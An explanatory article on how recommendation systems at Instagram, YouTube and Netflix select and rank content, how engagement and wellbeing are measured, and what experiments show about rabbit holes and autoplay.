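# How Recommendation Systems Choose and Order What Viewers See Next, and the Effects on Their Wellbeing

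## How a feed is chosen and ordered, and how wellbeing is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a large collection of videos, posts, songs, films, news articles or the like. The person usually sees the result as a feed, which is a list to scroll through, or as a row of suggestions beside whatever is playing. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Netflix all depend on such systems. The companies that run them can record in detail what people open, how long they stay and when they return. It is much harder to find out whether people are glad of the time they spent, or feel better or worse for it. Researchers, regulators and courts are now considering that question.

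### From schedules to personalised ranking

Before the web, editors chose what people saw. Every reader of a newspaper got the same front page, and every viewer of a television channel got the same evening schedule. Early social media let users choose which accounts to follow, then showed them those accounts' posts with the newest first, which is called a chronological feed. Reshare buttons later allowed a post to reach people who didn't follow its author.

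Ranking by prediction came from online shops. Amazon introduced large-scale recommendations in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Both relied on collaborative filtering, essentially "customers who bought this also bought that". Social media companies adopted the idea in the 2010s. In 2010 Facebook used a hand-written formula, EdgeRank, that multiplied an estimate of how much a user cared about the poster by a fixed weight for the type of post, and lowered the result as the post aged. Machine-learned predictions soon replaced it. Twitter and Instagram moved away from chronological feeds in 2016. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds that year, so their order mattered a great deal. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance also launched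 in 2016, built its main feed almost entirely on prediction.

Personalised ranking keeps people on an app for longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, several of which had kept some users on a chronological feed for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and came back less often, and the gap lasted for months or years. The gap can't be attributed to prediction alone, because the ordinary feeds also ranked posts on many other factors and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters.

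### One feed request, from history to predictions

Instagram's Explore page, where people find posts they have not seen before, is a good example because Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore Recommendations System* (2023) describes most of the system behind it.

When someone opens the page, the system fetches what they recently liked, saved, shared or watched, along with context such as language, location and device. Behaviour is the most useful part because there is so much of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos.

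The next step is retrieval, the first stage of selection, which cuts the collection to a few hundred or thousand candidates. Explore draws on billions of items, and scoring them all for each visitor would take far too long, so it combines several quick sources, such as trending posts, posts popular nearby, and posts similar to ones the person has liked. One source is a "two tower" model, a pair of neural networks, one for facts about the user and the other for facts about the item. Each network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user or item so that similar ones lie close together. Training moves a user's embedding towards the embeddings of items the user engaged with. Meta computes the item embeddings daily, so when a request arrives, the system only has to compute the user's embedding and look up its nearest neighbours. This is fast, but neither network can use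 information about the particular pairing, such as how often this person has liked this author's posts, which is usually the most predictive kind.

Filtering removes items that the platform's rules forbid or exclude from recommendation. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) place this step before retrieval but note that platforms may filter at several points.

Ranking, the later stage that scores and orders the candidates, happens twice on Explore. A light model scores thousands of candidates, and a heavy model then scores the best 100. Engineers train the light model to predict which items the heavy model would rank near the top. The heavy model can use the pairing information, and for each item it predicts at once how likely the person is to click, to like, and to press "see less". Most systems base these predictions on how similar people responded to similar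 posts.

The predictions are not very good for any single item. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. A high rank means only that a response is more likely than for the other candidates, even if it is still unlikely.

### Combining the predictions

The system now has several probabilities per item and needs one number to sort by. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

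score = (weight of action 1 × predicted probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × predicted probability of action 2) + …

Engineers often call this formula the value model. It gives a negative weight to actions that signal displeasure. On Explore, Meta gives clicks and likes positive weights and subtracts a term for "see less".

In this invented example, three posts compete for the top of one person's feed: a cousin's wedding photograph, a neighbour's request for a good plumber, and an angry post about a new parking scheme. A like has a weight of 1 and "see less" has a weight of −5. Only the weight of a reply differs between the last two columns.

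| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(see less) | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Plumber request | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

The lower reply weight puts the photograph first and the complaint last, and the higher weight reverses that order, even though the person, the posts and the predictions are the same. The three posts tie at 0.19 when the reply weight is 4. Above 4, the complaint ranks first, even though it is the post this person is most likely to ask to see less of.

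The weights therefore determine much of how a feed is ranked. Thorburn and colleagues found that platforms set them by hand, separately for each user, or with software that searches for the weights that perform best on an overriding metric. Weights also need revision when the interface changes. If designers enlarge the like button, more people press it and each like becomes a weaker signal. Real formulas also contain other terms, such as a penalty for posts that a classifier marks as probable clickbait. Most companies don't publish their weights, though X has published ranking code.

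### Reranking, display and the feedback loop

The formula is an example of pointwise scoring, which scores each item without regard to the others on the list. On its own, it can fill the top of a feed with ten posts about the same quarrel. Reranking changes the order of the ranked list to serve a further aim, most often variety. Explore, for example, can apply a rule against showing the same author's posts in a row. *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a primer from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, explains that variety has a commercial purpose because a repetitive feed may hold attention better today but wear people out over the longer term. Another solution, adopted by the Chinese video company Kuaishou, is session-wise generation, which produces a whole list of items together. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the broader move from scoring a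 fixed set of candidates to generating recommendations directly.

The app then displays the ranked list. Two design features that are not part of the ranking, autoplay and infinite scroll, increase the number of items a person sees. Autoplay starts the next video or episode without any action from the viewer. Infinite scroll loads more items whenever the user nears the bottom, so the feed has no last page. Both remove natural stopping points, where the viewer would have to decide to continue.

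Finally, the system logs what the person did and trains on the log. Explore's models can retrain every hour. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains later recommendations. Someone who watches two cooking videos gets more of them, watches some, and now has a history full of cooking. The system learns nothing about this person's taste for subjects it never showed, so engineers mix in some items whose appeal is uncertain. They also have to correct for position, because people attend more to whatever is at the top, and a click on the first post may reflect its place more than its content. Creators are part of the loop too, since they see which posts spread and make more like them.

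### What the metrics record and what they miss

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when people say a platform "maximises engagement", as they often do, they can be referring to four different things: the goals of the whole company, the yearly goals of a team, the results of the one- or two-week tests that decide whether a new feature launches, and the terms in the ranking formula. For example, a company can rank videos by predicted watch time and still judge the formula by how many people return the next month.

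A click records a person's interest before they have seen what they chose. To show the weakness of this measure, the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of web advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. If one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertisement counts as a success, and the measure leaves out the people who left the page in disgust.

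Watch time is the time a person spends playing a video, or the total over a session. It is harder to inflate with a misleading title, but it counts a minute that someone later regrets the same as a minute they enjoyed.

Likes, comments and shares take more effort and are often ambiguous. A like on a singer's photograph from an awards ceremony may be for the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and a comment may be a thank-you or an insult. A small share of users often produces most of these interactions, which therefore reflect those users' tastes much more than other people's. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

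Return visits, which the industry calls retention, come closest to what an advertising business needs. But any one change affects them slowly and slightly, and they do not show whether people return out of satisfaction or habit. In a Facebook test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the company removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active, so a two-week test would have been misleading. For such reasons, KGI's *Better Feeds* argues that platforms should exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the comparison.

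Platforms can also ask viewers what they want. The answers are called stated preferences, and they can differ widely from what viewers' behaviour suggests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the rules that Facebook's short-video feed had used to infer true interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that when the rules marked a video as a match for someone's interests, viewers agreed less than half the time. Meta now interrupts a random sample of sessions to ask how well the video matches the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main system's existing predictions, and its output becomes another term in the final score. Precision rose to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

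Surveys are also imperfect, because few people answer them and the system must predict everyone else's answers. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. People respond differently to "do you like this post?" and "is this post good for the world?", so the wording affects the results. Many people give 4 or 5 out of 5 to almost anything. A rating of one video also doesn't show how the person feels about the whole evening of viewing.

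### Measuring wellbeing

Wellbeing here means how people's lives or moods are going. Researchers measure it in several ways, and one can change without the others. The broadest measure is life satisfaction, in which people rate their life as a whole, often from 0 to 10. These ratings tend to reflect work, health and relationships far more than any app.

Questions about emotional state cover a shorter period. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, asked people how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Answers ranged from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). The researchers reversed the scores for depression and anxiety so that higher always meant better, then averaged the three into an index.

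Two longer questionnaires come from medicine. The PHQ-8 covers eight symptoms of depression, such as low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating. Respondents rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 24. A score of 10 is the usual cut-off for symptoms that may need attention. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven items. SAMHSA's *Symptoms of Generalized Anxiety Disorder among Adults* (2025), a US government brief, describes it as a validated screening measure. Its total runs from 0 to 21, also with a cut-off of 10, according to *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes*.

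Neither scale provides a diagnosis. *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* (Walther, Junker and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison with clinical interviews in which the PHQ-8 cut-off caught 86% of people with major depression and correctly cleared 86% of those without it. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed, the PHQ-8 would correctly flag 86 people and wrongly flag 126. Scores also shift for reasons unrelated to feeds. The share of German adults at or above the cut-off rose from 7.5% in 2020 to 14.8% in 2023.

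Some outcomes concern the viewing itself, such as sense of agency, which here means the feeling of deciding for oneself what to watch and for how long. Researchers usually ask people whether they feel "in control". In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app to name three things that made them feel most in control of their time there and three that made them feel least in control. Autoplay and recommendations mostly reduced the feeling, while search and playlists supported it. In design sessions with 13 users, those who opened the app for a specific purpose, such as cooking a recipe, wanted more control, while those who wanted to relax were content to let the app choose.

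A viewer regrets a session when they look back and wish they had spent the time differently. Measuring regret captures something that watch time does not, although people may also regret an evening they enjoyed because they feel they should have been asleep.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most studies of social media and wellbeing are correlational. They compare heavy users with light users, or follow the same people as their use changes. Such studies can reveal patterns worth investigating, but they cannot easily establish whether scrolling lowers mood, low mood leads to scrolling, or something else, such as loneliness, causes both. Allcott and colleagues tested the standard correlational methods by applying them to the participants in a large experiment. The correlational estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong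 sign.

An audit examines the recommendation system rather than the viewer. In the most common form, researchers set up test accounts, give each an age and a script of behaviour, and record what the feed delivers. Because they control the behaviour, they can show that lingering on one kind of video brings more of it. A test account has no mood, so this method can document exposure but can't show whether the exposure does harm. Other audits use real people's feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one and found that users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had chosen for them.

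Randomised experiments give the best evidence of cause. Chance decides who gets the changed feed, or who leaves the app, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Changing the order of posts tests only the effect of the order, while paying people to leave Instagram compares the whole app with whatever they do instead. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, participants spent the freed time on other apps. Both kinds of experiment usually run for weeks, and neither shows what would happen if people's friends all got the changed feed or left the app too. Participants may also be unusual, since fewer than 1% of the people Allcott and colleagues invited completed the study.

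Many of these experiments report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome typically varies across people. This makes results from different scales comparable but doesn't show how large a change would feel. An improvement of 0.05 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues found effects of 0.060 SD for leaving Facebook and 0.041 SD for leaving Instagram, and they equate the average effect to 3.8% of people answering that they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average.

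A difference of 0.05 SD is close to imperceptible for one person, but it can still matter across a population. If symptom scores followed a bell curve and 10% of people scored above a cut-off, a worsening of 0.05 SD across the population would raise that share to about 10.9%, or nine more people in every thousand.

A simple experiment needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than that over one to six months, so many experiments would miss a real effect. An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change among a tenth of them, and a run of diet videos that most people scroll past can do real damage to someone with an eating disorder.

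## YouTube: from counting clicks to predicting satisfaction

YouTube has changed the target of its recommender system several times since 2008, mostly because the previous target rewarded videos that viewers did not value. It moved from views to watch time, and then to watch time that viewers would rate highly.

### From views to watch time

Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, describes this history in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The early system ranked videos by popularity and put them on one "Trending" page, so a person who mostly watched cooking videos was shown the most popular sport and music. Few people watched the videos on that page, and most viewing began with a search or a link from another site. YouTube then introduced personalised suggestions based on collaborative filtering.

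In 2011 YouTube found that clicks, an obvious measure of success, often did not lead to real viewing. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights, who clicks on one promising thumbnail after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 the company added watch time as a measure, so that 20 minutes spent watching highlights would count for more than a few seconds of commentary. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company accepted the drop to make its recommendations more useful.

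Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube rebuilt its service and business model around watch time, and that such metrics also influence how it pays staff. Critics inside and outside the company said the new target rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

### How a click model came to predict watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes YouTube's system at the time, which used one neural network to find candidate videos and another to rank them. YouTube has since replaced much of that system, but its method for predicting watch time is still a clear example of how engineers build a target into a model.

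The ranking network used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting whether something will happen, such as a click. Its output can be read as odds, the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. In ordinary training, every impression (one display of a video to one viewer) counts equally. The 2016 system weighted impressions differently, as puhuk explains in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. Impressions without a click had a weight of 1, and those with a click were weighted by how long the person then watched.

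With those weights, the odds that the model learns are the total seconds watched divided by the number of impressions without a click. The quantity YouTube wanted was the total seconds watched divided by all impressions. The two are close because most impressions don't lead to a click. This invented example compares a misleading video with a useful one:

| | Misleading video | Useful video |
|---|---|---|
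| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 80 | 30 |
| Average viewing after a click | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Total viewing | 2,400 seconds | 9,000 seconds |
| Odds the model learns | 2,400 ÷ 920 = 2.61 | 9,000 ÷ 970 = 9.28 |
| Actual viewing per impression | 2.40 seconds | 9.00 seconds |

A system that ranked by clicks would put the misleading video first, because its click rate is 8% and the useful video's is 3%. The weighted model puts the useful video first, and the odds it computes are within 9% of the true number of seconds for both videos. The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If half of all impressions led to a click, the odds would be twice the true figure.

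The method solved the problem of deceptive thumbnails, but people could still spend time on videos they later regretted watching. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

### Asking some viewers and predicting the rest

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company changed the recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 YouTube also had an internal metric called "quality watch time", although it was still deciding what counted as quality.

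By 2021 YouTube was calling its measure "valued watchtime". The company asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and only videos with four or five stars count towards valued watchtime. It also asks viewers why they gave that rating, for instance whether a highly rated video was inspirational or meaningful.

Viewers don't rate most of the videos they watch, so YouTube trains a model to predict the missing ratings, much as Meta does for Facebook's short videos. The model learns which combinations of viewer, video and behaviour tend to go with high or low scores, and predicts ratings for everyone, including people who have never answered a survey. To check the model's accuracy, YouTube withholds some real ratings from training and compares the predictions with them.

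In an invented example, the model gives a viewer a 30% chance of rating a 20-minute video four or five stars, and an 80% chance for a 10-minute video. If the viewer would finish either one, ranking by watch time puts the longer video first. But its expected valued watchtime is 6 minutes, compared with 8 for the shorter video, so ranking by this target can favour a video that takes less of the viewer's time.

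Shares and likes help predict satisfaction because people are, on average, more satisfied with videos they share or like. The system adjusts the weight of these signals for each person, so if someone shares everything, including videos they rate one or two stars, their shares count for little.

### Several predictions at once, corrected for position

Once YouTube had added satisfaction to watch time as a target, its ranking model had to predict several kinds of behaviour that could conflict. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) described a ranker for the suggestions beside a playing video. The ranker predicted both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and signs of satisfaction, such as likes.

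Using one network for all these predictions saves computation, but training it to predict clicks better can make it worse at predicting likes. The 2019 system used a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks that all process the same information about the viewer and the video. For each prediction, another small network, called a gate, sets how much weight each expert gets. The gate for clicks might draw mostly on one expert and the gate for likes on another, while both use a third, so related predictions can share only what they have in common.

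The ranker also had to correct for position bias, the extra clicks a video gets for being at the top of the list. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* describes how, without a correction, those clicks feed back into training and help keep the video there.

The solution was a separate small network, the "shallow tower", whose inputs include the video's position on the page. During training, the system adds this network's output to the main network's and uses the sum to predict whether the viewer will click. In an invented example, the main network's output alone corresponds to a 4.7% chance of a click, and adding the small network's output for first place raises it to 11.9%. Because the small network accounts for the advantage of first place, the main network's output doesn't have to include it. When the system ranks new videos, it leaves out the position and compares them as if they all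 had the same place on the page.

For years, the value model that combined these predictions was a hand-designed formula that engineers tuned. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) replaced it on YouTube with a model that uses reinforcement learning to maximise long-term satisfaction over a whole list of recommendations. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the longer-term results of its choices.

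### Candidates from a language model

The biggest recent change is in retrieval. YouTube's earlier retrieval models stored a separate embedding for each of millions of videos, and these embeddings made up nearly all of the models' parameters. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts a large language model from Google's Gemini family to generate the codes of videos a person might want. The system now supplies candidates for both long videos and Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed.

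Each video first needs a semantic ID, a short series of tokens based on its content. Neural networks turn information such as the video's text, images and sound into embeddings, which an encoder merges into one. The system compares this embedding with 2,048 standard ones and records the number of the closest as the first token. It then subtracts that standard embedding, matches the remainder against a second set of 1,024, and repeats the process with a third set of 512, and so on. Early tokens therefore describe a video roughly, and later ones add detail. Two recordings of jazz piano might share their first two tokens and differ in the third. An extra term in the training objective favours similar IDs for videos that people often watch together, so the IDs also reflect viewing habits.

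The engineers then add these tokens to the language model's vocabulary and continue its training on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the examples are watch histories, and the other half link the codes to titles, descriptions, captions and similar text. A final round of training teaches the model to predict the code of the next video a person clicked on. Clicks with better engagement and satisfaction signals are more likely to be included in this round.

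When a person opens YouTube, the model can use roughly the last 100 videos they watched to generate several probable codes, which the system looks up in a collection of billions of videos. More than 95% of the codes match a real video.

He and colleagues tested PLUM by adding its candidates to the existing pool. For a fair comparison, the control group got the same number of extra candidates from the best existing retrieval model.

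| Change from adding PLUM | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click-through rate | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

PLUM also drew on a much wider range of videos than the older model, with 95% of what it showed spread across 2.6 times as many long videos and 13 times as many Shorts. Viewers spent 28% less time per view on its long videos but watched a 32% larger fraction of each one. This suggests that PLUM chose shorter videos that suited people better, which a system ranking purely by minutes watched would have been less likely to choose.

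*Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second use for semantic IDs. A ranking model works better if it has information about the content of everything a person has watched. But an embedding of 256 numbers for each of 200 past videos comes to 51,200 numbers per training example, which is too much data to store and move at YouTube's scale. The new system stores only the semantic IDs and rebuilds approximate embeddings from them when needed.

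The main result was a rise in "Online Satisfied Engagement", a private YouTube metric that combines prolonged watch time with positive actions such as likes and saves. Across the site, it rose by 0.09% when the engineers changed the ranking of videos suggested beside the one playing, by 0.08% when they changed the homepage ranking, and by 0.06% when they changed a retrieval model. Because YouTube has so many users, even these small increases were statistically significant.

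As Li and colleagues describe it, the metric measures behaviour, despite its name. Because it includes likes and saves, it is harder to raise with videos that people merely leave running, but it includes no direct question about whether the time was worthwhile. A viewer who liked six videos in a row would raise it even if they regretted the hour afterwards.

### Summaries of a viewer's interests

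Language models can also describe a person's tastes in words. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, built such a system at Google for an unnamed video platform with billions of users. The system groups a person's recent videos by subject and gives a sample of the titles to a small language model. The model writes a label for each group and suggests three related subjects that may be new to the person. Grouping makes the labels more specific. The model produced "bengali tv shows" from a plain list of titles, but named particular series when the titles were grouped.

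The researchers surveyed thousands of American users, showing each three videos from their own history. Those who remembered the videos then rated the label. Over 80% said it summarised the videos "very" or "extremely" closely, and 71% said they were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject. In a second survey, 57% preferred the new labels to topics from an existing database, and another 20% rated the two equally.

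These answers show that the labels were accurate, but not whether people were happier with the feed that the labels produced. Someone can be interested in more videos about a subject without being glad afterwards to have watched them. Some evidence on behaviour comes from a live test of more than 30 days, in which watch time and the number of topics people engaged with each rose by 0.04%, and active users rose by 0.03%.

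The test also showed how later stages can reduce how often viewers see new subjects. Videos from the exploratory suggestions received 41% fewer impressions than videos from the summaries of existing interests, but when people saw the exploratory videos, they were 13.6% more likely to watch them.

### How far predicted ratings improve on watch time

Unlike watch time, a predicted rating can distinguish between two videos that a person watches for the same length of time. Using predicted ratings also doesn't have to reduce viewing. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that training another short-video platform's ranking on questionnaire answers raised both satisfaction and watch time in a seven-day test. The choice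 is harder for a company when satisfaction rises but watch time falls, and tests in which both rise give little evidence of which it would then prioritize.

A large platform can manage with a low survey response rate if the people who answer are a random sample, but people who feel strongly may answer more often. Suppose 1,000 viewers receive a survey and exactly half are satisfied. If 4% of the satisfied viewers answer and only 2% of the others do, the company gets 20 good ratings and 10 bad ones, and concludes that two-thirds of viewers are satisfied. Setting some answers aside to check predictions, as YouTube does, can't reveal this error, because those answers come from the same kind of people. Google researchers Traverse, Potter and colleagues addressed this problem in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020). It persists on at least one short-video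 platform, where *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) reports small but consistent gains from correcting biased satisfaction labels.

Ratings also depend on who is watching. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that loyal fans tend to approve of whatever their favourite channels publish. For example, the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, which critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Organised groups can also push scores down, as viewers angry about YouTube's policies did to its 2018 year-in-review video.

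The most important weakness for wellbeing is that each rating covers one video, not the whole session. Someone who watches twelve ten-minute videos after midnight might honestly give each one four stars. All two hours would count as valued watchtime, even if the person was exhausted at work the next day and wished they had gone to bed. Predicting the ratings perfectly would not fix this, because no question covers sleep, work or time with other people.

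Measuring those effects requires different questions and longer tests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that most platforms don't keep a comparison group for longer than a business quarter, and that many use surveys to track general sentiment but don't train their feeds on the answers. YouTube has gone further by predicting ratings for everyone. These predictions better measure whether people liked a video, but they don't measure wellbeing.

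### Testing for "rabbit holes"

Viewers can be satisfied with videos that misinform them. Goodrow gives the example of someone who is very happy with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore sometimes overrides its predictions of satisfaction. Human evaluators judge the accuracy and potential harm of a sample of videos, and YouTube trains a model to reproduce their judgements. The system then demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules. The company says that after it began doing this in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

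The policy followed years of criticism that YouTube led people into rabbit holes, which are sequences of steadily more extreme recommendations. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known version of this argument in 2018, when she wrote that YouTube moved viewers from videos of Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants. A related but weaker claim is that people end up in filter bubbles, where the recommendations they get mostly match the views they already hold.

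Later audits found little sign of rabbit holes. In a 2024 study, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues built automated accounts that first copied the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then continued with what those people had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. Accounts that followed the recommendations generally saw less partisan material, and an extremist history soon stopped affecting recommendations once an account switched to moderate videos. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) reports one of the researchers as saying that a person who followed the recommendations at random would probably consume less radical content than usual. Another team, which ran 100,000 automated accounts, argued that YouTube does direct right-wing users towards extreme videos, although the increase along a sequence of videos was small.

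Automated accounts can't show how recommendations affect people's opinions, so Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four real YouTube recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned participants to balanced recommendations, with two from each side, or slanted ones, with three that shared the slant of the video just watched and one that opposed it. Participants watched up to five videos, spending 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about their views a week before and immediately afterwards.

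The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed on the site. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer if their recommendations were slanted. In another, moderates who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner with slanted recommendations.

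Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in the experiment that used a sample from the polling company YouGov. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, and the choice of the first video did slightly influence moderates who then got slanted recommendations.

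The fourth experiment directly tested whether a rabbit hole changes people's opinions. Liu and colleagues showed 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on opinions. The researchers had to construct these sequences because the real recommendations they collected did not become more extreme, and very extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

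This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people, but much weaker evidence about a teenager who spends months on one subject. The sessions were short, the recommendations did not draw on participants' own histories, and the experiments could have missed a small group of susceptible people. They measured political attitudes, so they have little bearing on the mental health harm at issue in the Los Angeles verdict against YouTube.

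Language models could change the balance again if they take over more of the ranking. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had three models reorder YouTube's own lists of suggestions using real viewing histories. When the only instruction was to match the viewer's history, the new order narrowed the range of political views near the top. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos higher for viewers who had already watched such material. A classifier identified these videos, and human judges agreed with only 62% of those it flagged. Adding instructions to broaden the range of views and demote extreme material substantially reduced the problem in all three models, and their lists still matched viewers' interests better than YouTube's original order.

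## Netflix: what happens when the next episode no longer plays by itself

On YouTube, the recommender system picks each video from a huge collection. The episodes of a television series have a fixed order, so the main decision is whether the next one plays automatically. Netflix autoplays it by default. Because viewers can switch autoplay off, researchers could measure how much longer it keeps people watching.

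### How the countdown works

When an episode reaches its closing credits, a "Next Episode" button appears in the corner of the screen. If autoplay is on, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer does something. If autoplay is off, the viewer has to press the button to start it.

The setting therefore determines whether a viewer who does nothing, because they are undecided, distracted or asleep, keeps watching. With autoplay on, stopping requires an action within a few seconds, often just after a cliffhanger. Other services work similarly. According to HBO Max's *How does autoplay work?*, its countdown lasts ten seconds, and dismissing it only delays the next episode until the credits have finished.

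In 2023, Netflix users could turn off autoplay only in a web browser, though most of them watched on televisions. The switch is now also in the phone app and applies to all of a person's devices, as iDownloadBlog's *How to fix next episode of a TV show not auto-playing* explains. A separate switch controls whether trailers autoplay, according to Netflix's *How to turn preview autoplay on or off*.

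Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues interviewed 20 regular Netflix users about how much control they felt they had (*Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, 2023). Many watched alone to escape or improve their mood, and willingly let Netflix make some decisions for them. But autoplay and the lack of natural stopping points often led them to watch more than they had planned. Interviews can't measure how much more they watched, so some of the same researchers, at the University of Chicago, ran an experiment.

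### The Chicago experiment

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment with 76 American adults, drawn from 1,203 people the researchers screened on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All of them watched Netflix at least three times a week, had used the same account for at least six months and had never turned autoplay off. The researchers randomly assigned 38 to turn it off and 38 to leave it on. A browser extension checked the setting throughout the study, which lasted 10 to 17 days, depending on how quickly each person completed the surveys.

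People often misjudge how much they watch, so participants requested their viewing records from Netflix, as privacy laws allow. The records listed what each person had played, when and for how long, during the study and in the six months before it. The researchers treated viewings less than ten minutes apart as one session. About 86% of viewing time went to series, where autoplay matters most.

The study needed a control group because taking part can change how much people watch. Both groups watched more per day than they had in the previous six months, but the increase was smaller in the group without autoplay. The effect of autoplay is the difference between the two increases. For example, if daily viewing had risen from 50 to 80 minutes in the control group and from 50 to 59 minutes in the group without autoplay, the effect would be 21 minutes.

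| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Pause between viewings in a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No significant change |

The longer pauses came to far less than the 17.6 minutes, so most of the effect must come from people stopping earlier. With 45-minute episodes, sessions would shorten by that much on average if about four in ten ended one episode sooner. The researchers found no sign that people came back sooner to catch up, although a study this small could have missed a modest change.

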